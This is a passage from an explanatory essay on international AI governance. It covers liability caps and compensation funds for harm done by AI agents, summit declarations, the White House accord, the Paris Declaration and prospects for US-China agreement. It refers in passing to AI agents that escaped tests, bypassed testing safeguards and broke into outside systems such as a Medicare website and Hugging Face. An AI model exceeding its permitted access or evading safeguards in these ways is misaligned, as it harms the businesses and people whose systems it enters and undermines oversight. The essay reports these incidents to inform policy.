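The vaccine scheme covered deaths and permanent impairments. It could pay people in war zones and in countries with weak courts, but anyone who accepted its money gave up the right to sue over the same injury.

### When the loss is bigger than the cap

Suppose an AI treaty provided compensation in three layers. The company that runs an agent must carry $100 million of insurance. A pool financed by large developers provides up to $300 million more, and member governments provide up to another $200 million. An agent then corrupts the records of 8,000 businesses in several countries, costing each of them $100,000, or $800 million in all.

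| Who pays | Millions of dollars | Total each business has received |
|---|---|---|
| The company's insurer | 100 | $12,500 |
| The developers' pool | 300 | $50,000 |
| Member governments | 200 | $75,000 |
| Nobody | 200 | $75,000 |

Each business bears a quarter of its loss, which is still much better than receiving only the insurer's $12,500. If someone had run the agent anonymously, no insurer would pay the first $100 million. The pool could cover that amount too, as the oil fund does when a tanker's owner cannot pay, and each business would still receive $75,000.

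A shortfall like this occurred after the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002. The expected claims far exceeded the money available, so the oil fund at first paid victims only 15% of their losses. The Spanish government paid many of the victims itself.

A cap can also look unfair when the company behaved badly. Tanker owners lose their cap if they caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. Under such a rule, lawyers for the 8,000 businesses would want to know whether the company had ignored warnings, as OpenAI did in June. They would again argue about mental states, but only over the last $200 million.

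### Does the comparison hold for AI?

In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio called for governments to make AI companies buy nuclear-style insurance. The researcher Cristian Trout had proposed in 2024 that developers of the most advanced models should bear strict, exclusive but limited liability for catastrophes, with compulsory insurance. He expected insurers to inspect developers and press for stricter safety rules, as they have in the nuclear industry. The European Parliament had already suggested a fund in 2017 for victims of damage by uninsured robots.

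Tran doubts that choosing a single party to bear liability for AI would be easy. A nuclear reactor's operator is usually a large company with one site and plenty of money, whereas an AI agent's deployer might be a freight broker or a start-up that a single claim would bankrupt. Making the developer liable instead would solve the money problem but might be unfair. A reactor's operator is liable even for damage caused by terrorism, so under the same rule a developer might have to pay for what criminals did with its model. Tran also worries that such liability could slow useful development.

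AI agents have no fixed site, but neither do oil tankers, which liability rules already cover. Victims of an oil spill sue where the pollution caused damage, and tankers need proof of insurance to enter a member state's port, even if their own country has not joined the treaty. Governments could likewise require insurance from anyone who sells agents in their markets. But the agent that entered the Medicare website was not for sale in Australia, so this rule would not have required its developer to insure it.

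Victims of an oil spill don't always have to identify the ship to be compensated. In February 2021, tar washed up along Israel's coast, and the oil fund agreed to compensate victims although nobody had established which tanker was responsible. European countries have similar funds for people injured by hit-and-run drivers. Supporters of an AI fund can cite these examples to answer the objection that a downloaded model may have no identifiable or solvent operator.

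A harder objection to answer is that victims may be unable to prove an AI agent was involved at all. Israel could at least show that the tar was crude oil of a kind that tankers carry. The warehouse owner would see little difference between a malformed request sent by an agent and one sent by a human hacker. Many genuine victims would get nothing if the fund demanded proof, but without that requirement it could end up paying for ordinary cybercrime worldwide. The fund could begin with cases where a developer's records or a technical investigation confirmed an agent's involvement, but this would exclude many victims of open-weight models.

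Someone also has to finance compensation. Tran warns that public money could leave companies with the profits and taxpayers with the losses, and sees a weaker case for public funding of AI than of vaccines because AI's outputs are not clearly a public good. An industry pool avoids this problem. Under the existing pool for American nuclear reactors, each operator may have to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor after an accident at another operator's plant. A similar pool for AI might make OpenAI pay for harm done with a competitor's free model. An AI fund could also charge large buyers of AI chips, much as the oil fund collects its levy from companies that receive oil, whether or not they own tankers.

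Private insurance may not be available for the worst cases. Lloyd's insurers have begun to cover some AI losses, but Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that Great American, AIG and W.R. Berkley were looking to exclude AI liabilities caused by systemic risks. Supporters would reply that this is why a cap and a pool are needed, since insurers are more willing to cover a loss when they know its maximum size.

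Rival countries might set up competing funds. Tran points out that the two main nuclear regimes operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a country that belonged to one did not automatically create liability to victims in countries that belonged to the other. Similarly, if the United States and China each led an AI fund, a business in D might not be compensated for harm from a country that belonged to a different fund.

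Companies could start paying victims before governments agree on liability rules. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England in 1967, tanker owners set up a voluntary compensation scheme that took effect in October 1969. The first oil liability treaty did not come into force until 1975. A few large AI developers are already searching their records for intrusions by their own agents, and they could set up a similar scheme to compensate the victims.

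## Do existing agreements bind the countries and companies that matter?

Existing agreements on AI have the same limit as the tanker owners' scheme of 1969, which could help victims only if the ship's owner had joined it. Oweke finds that they all suffer from limited scope, exclusive membership, a lack of enforcement, or some combination of these.

| Agreement or forum | Who takes part | What they promise | What it leaves out | What happens on breach |
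|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Voluntary cooperation | Binding duties | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and researchers | Discussion | Military AI | There is nothing to breach |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified | Respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National security, defence and most research | Reporting and negotiation, once it is in force |
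| G7 Hiroshima process | Companies that volunteer | Public reports on how they manage risk | Independent checks | No penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | A date for finishing the audits | No penalty |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies | Shared testing methods, shutdown mechanisms and information on incidents | Sensitive test results | No stated consequence |

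None of these agreements legally binds the United States or China today. National and regional laws do bind companies, although *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the EU's AI Act one of the few binding frameworks in force anywhere.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

After Bletchley in 2023, governments held AI summits in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

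About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit. The United States and Britain refused, and US Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The United States and China both signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit a year later. But the governments described their joint projects as voluntary, so signing committed the United States to very little.

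The most specific promises are those that companies made in Seoul. Sixteen developers, and later 20, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. The signatories included American companies such as OpenAI and Meta, and Chinese ones such as Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

The companies had promised to publish these policies by the Paris summit. Ten months after the summit, the research group METR counted 12 companies that had done so. Each company sets its own limit and can change it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping alone made little sense while competitors carried on. That argument supports a shared rule, but the companies in Seoul had not agreed on one.

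### What can the UN's Global Dialogue decide?

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers promised on the UN's event page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, that for the first time "every country has a seat at the table of AI". Governments, companies and academics discussed safety, access to computing and the effects of AI on society, but they did not negotiate rules.

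Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, describes general calls for cooperation and for a move from abstract ethics to practical measures. It mentions no new duty for any government or company.

The Dialogue is supposed to work in stages to turn the UN scientific panel's findings into commitments. The panel publishes a report, governments debate it, and the two ambassadors who chair the meeting summarise the discussion. After the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, its chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members asked for both the panel and the Dialogue.

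The panel found no concrete expectations about when a person must be able to stop an agent. Governments could agree in New York that being able to stop agents is a priority, then that every agent needs an emergency stop, and finally that each government will require one by law. A government that dislikes the idea can weaken it at any of these stages, because the UN usually seeks consensus.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that it was too late to ask for a halt to AI development, but that governments should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Such a treaty sets out principles and creates institutions, as the UN's climate convention does (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Governments can add detailed duties later. Balakrishnan also suggested an institution to set technical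 standards, with the ITU and the IAEA as examples.

The climate convention sets a slow precedent. Scientists published their first major assessment for governments in 1990, and governments adopted the convention in 1992. They agreed on binding emission limits in Kyoto in 1997, which took effect in 2005. If AI followed the same schedule, starting with the UN panel's report in 2026, binding limits would take effect in 2041. The Kyoto limits also did not bind the two largest emitters, because the United States never ratified them and China, as a developing country, had none.

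Governments acted much faster to protect the ozone layer. They adopted a framework convention in 1985 and added limits on harmful chemicals in 1987, and the limits took effect in 1989. A few companies made most of these chemicals and were already developing substitutes. AI also has few leading developers, but they cannot replace a risky agent with a substitute that customers would hardly notice.

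### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page, the 21 signatories in late October 2026 included the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain, but not China.

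Only the EU had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a Council member. At least four more signatories therefore have to ratify the convention, which takes effect about three months after the requirements are met. Even then, it will bind the United States only if the United States ratifies it.

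Countries that join the convention must make sure AI systems respect human rights, and that people whose rights a system violates can get a remedy. But they do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would probably still apply if an agent escaped from a test and took patients' records, but this is less clear if it took aggregated statistics from the Medicare website.

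Each country also chooses whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the rules through the AI Act, so the convention may add little to what companies in the EU already have to do. Allowing this choice helped negotiators keep the United States involved, but it means an American company could face quite different duties from a Norwegian one under the same treaty.

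Once the convention is in force, its members will report to each other on what they have done, but nobody will be able to fine a country that does too little. The warehouse owner in D could not rely on the convention in any case, because two weeks of lost orders would be hard to present as a violation of human rights.

### The G7's questionnaire

The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies started the Hiroshima process in 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions, including testing models before and after release, reporting incidents and investing in security. China is not a G7 member, so the process does not include its government.

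Since February 2025, companies have been able to fill in a long questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The questions are the same for everyone, so a foreign regulator can compare companies without asking each one.

But the companies write their own answers, which the OECD does not audit. A developer could accurately describe its procedure for handling incidents and still take 29 days to warn a foreign health agency, as OpenAI did.

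### How an incident-reporting proposal changed in seven weeks

Finland and Norway led a group of governments that wanted to go further. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission. It mentioned AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and entered real-world systems. The signatories included Germany, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China had not signed.

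The leaders wanted mandatory testing before deployment, but they asked companies to write the safety protocols. They asked UN members only to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. This wording is softer than Garekar's description of the call as one for binding government oversight in place of companies regulating themselves.

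Leaders met online on 28 October and in Paris on 9 November. What they said about sharing incident reports changed between the two meetings.

| Date | Occasion | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | The Finnish-Norwegian call | Governments should coordinate standards, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" |
| 28 October | Online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission | Singapore proposes a pilot |
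| 9 November | Paris Declaration | Signatories recognise the value of aligning their categories, and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which interested countries would agree on categories of AI incident and what to report, exchange the reports securely, and find out what worked before considering a wider system. Small groups of countries from different regions would each lead the work on one subject. He also wanted to include near misses that no law requires anyone to report, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

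Follow-on meetings can be useful. The call had no method for sharing incidents, and Singapore offered one five weeks later. But the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) only declares its signatories' commitment to early warning systems, without adopting Singapore's pilot or setting a date. Singapore did not sign the declaration, and only five of the nine countries that did had been on the call's original list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other four were France, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain.

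The Paris Declaration was also an advance because nine companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The developers among them promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Many earlier promises did not cover internal use, which is when the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions happened.

The governments also recognised that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. Declarations on AI rarely mention this. The governments' stated reasons were to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty, but these aims could conflict when legislators draft the law.

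### Who will audit the AI companies?

On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed the White House accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to make sure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump compared the agreement to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

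In July 2023, under President Joe Biden, seven companies had already promised security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

| Date | What happened to the promise |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies promise testing partly by independent experts |
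| July 2024 | Apple becomes the sixteenth company to join |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies promise to work with independent auditors |
| October 2026 | The White House task force for the accord adopts its charter |
| 3 December 2026 | The task force and the companies agree on deadlines |
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for hiring an auditor |
| No date | Deadline for finishing an audit |

*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (The White House, 2024) covers Apple's decision, and *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) covers the charter. All six companies in the 2026 accord except SpaceX had already joined the 2023 commitments. The companies are due to have hired auditors about 41 months after the first commitments.

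The earlier promise had some effect, as several developers let outside testers, including government institutes, examine models before release. But the promise concerned testing before release, so it did little about a model a company used only for its own research, such as the one behind the Medicare breach.

The companies must also form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary.

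A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Outsiders would need to know what the auditor was allowed to examine, whether that included internal models, and what the company changed afterwards to judge whether the promise has worked. None of the five published deadlines requires a company to release that information or to warn a foreign organisation that an agent has entered its systems.

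*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline. Breaking it could still have legal consequences, because the FTC can treat a company's false public promise as a deceptive practice. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

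### Which developers are missing?

Between them, the Seoul commitments, the White House accord and the Paris Declaration include most of the leading American developers, but few Chinese ones.

| Developer | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (now owned by SpaceX) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
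| Z.ai | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No |

Alibaba and DeepSeek did join 15 other companies in making Chinese safety commitments in December 2024. These also include testing and transparency, but they were made separately, to a Chinese industry body. If a Chinese agent damaged the systems of a warehouse owner in D, the owner could not cite any promise that the two companies had made jointly with their American competitors.

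Signing two of the agreements in the table may also bind a signatory less than one enforceable duty would. OpenAI had joined both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What do the different governments want?

The Trump administration prefers to deal with American companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". US policy also aims to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Trump described the accord with the six companies as "a form of protection", but he was speaking mainly to an American audience.

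China says it wants global governance, with the UN at its centre. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for respect for national sovereignty and equal rights to develop AI, and opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups". The last point is partly a complaint about American chip restrictions. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither the initiative nor the action plan released with the 2025 proposal gives foreigners a right to inspect Chinese developers.

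Officials from the two governments first met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither provided a way to check this. By late September 2026, efforts to set up a new dialogue were still "nascent", in Garekar's word.

European governments are more willing to accept binding rules. The EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention in May 2026, and the president of the European Commission signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. But the EU has postponed most of its rules on high-risk AI. Member states do not all join the same initiatives. Germany, for example, signed the call but not the Paris Declaration.

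Developing countries have a different priority, which is access to AI. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN and co-chair of the Global Dialogue, said "The AI divide is real" and described countries that still struggle with basic connectivity. In an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), her co-chair, Estonia's Rein Tammsaar, said developing countries feared that AI would advance too quickly for them ever to catch up. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call, which includes a promise to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI.

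These aims suggest a bargain like the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Developing countries might accept common AI safety rules in return for computing power and access to models. They would gain little if the US government could still cut off that access overnight, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

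### Why enforceable terms are hard to agree

Chatham House, a London think tank, considers cooperation on AI "near impossible" under present conditions. It argues that the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them through a treaty. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Each government also fears that the other will gain a decisive advantage from advanced AI.

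The think tank doubts that anyone else can break the deadlock. The UN can't overrule its members, and the EU has become more worried about competitiveness. Developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology, which gives them reason to put access before strict rules.

Regulators are also short of money and experts. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while industry estimates put the large cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026 alone. This comparison overstates regulators' weakness, since most of that capital pays for buildings and chips. An aviation regulator can ground an airliner without having the money to build one. But a regulator does need enough legal power to make developers answer its questions, and enough experts to understand the answers.

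Weak penalties deter even less when violations are hard to detect. Suppose a thorough audit would cost a company $100 million, mostly through product delays, and outsiders would have a 10% chance of discovering a superficial one. Cheating would save the company money on average unless getting caught cost it more than $1 billion. A maximum fine under the EU AI Act, 3% of yearly sales, would exceed that amount only for a company with sales above about $33 billion. If inspectors raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty just above $200 million would be enough. The White House accord has no formal penalty, so a company would be deterred only by how its customers or investors might react, or by the risk that a regulator would act under another law.

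Chatham House expects a durable system to emerge only after a crisis makes doing nothing clearly worse than coordinating. The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, and within 16 weeks governments and companies produced the Finnish-Norwegian call, the White House accord and the Paris Declaration. But the incidents did little direct damage, and the promises that followed were mostly voluntary.

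### Why rivals might still agree

The case against the United States accepting international rules is weaker for accidents and crime than for military competition. Washington can regulate OpenAI but not a Chinese developer whose agent escapes from a test and enters an American hospital's computers. Beijing likewise cannot regulate an American developer whose agent does the same in China. Criminals can also use any country's open-weight models to attack people in either country, so both governments would gain from early warnings and shared methods of containment.

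A dozen or so companies, mostly American or Chinese, develop most of the leading models, so an agreement could be useful with few members. This also makes it easier to identify who must change something, but one refusal can leave a large gap in the agreement's coverage.

Domestic pressure could matter too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times. Trump has supported the industry's rapid growth but still wanted to appear in public with a safety agreement. But voters who want safer AI do not necessarily want a treaty, and a national law might satisfy them.

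Rivals have made agreements before, with mixed results. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 2015, the United States and China promised not to hack each other to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

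A more successful agreement, also from 1972, dealt with dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks on each other's ships. Officers met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement needed no inspectors because each captain could see what the other ship was doing, and it lasted through the rest of the Cold War.

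The United States and China could make a similar promise about AI agents. Each government would warn the other when it learned that a developer on its territory had lost control of an agent that then entered computers in the other country. The victims could check the warning against their own systems, so neither government would have to show the other a model's weights. Unlike with warships, they could not easily tell if a warning had been withheld. But a government that later traced an intrusion to the other country would at least have a specific promise to cite in its complaint.
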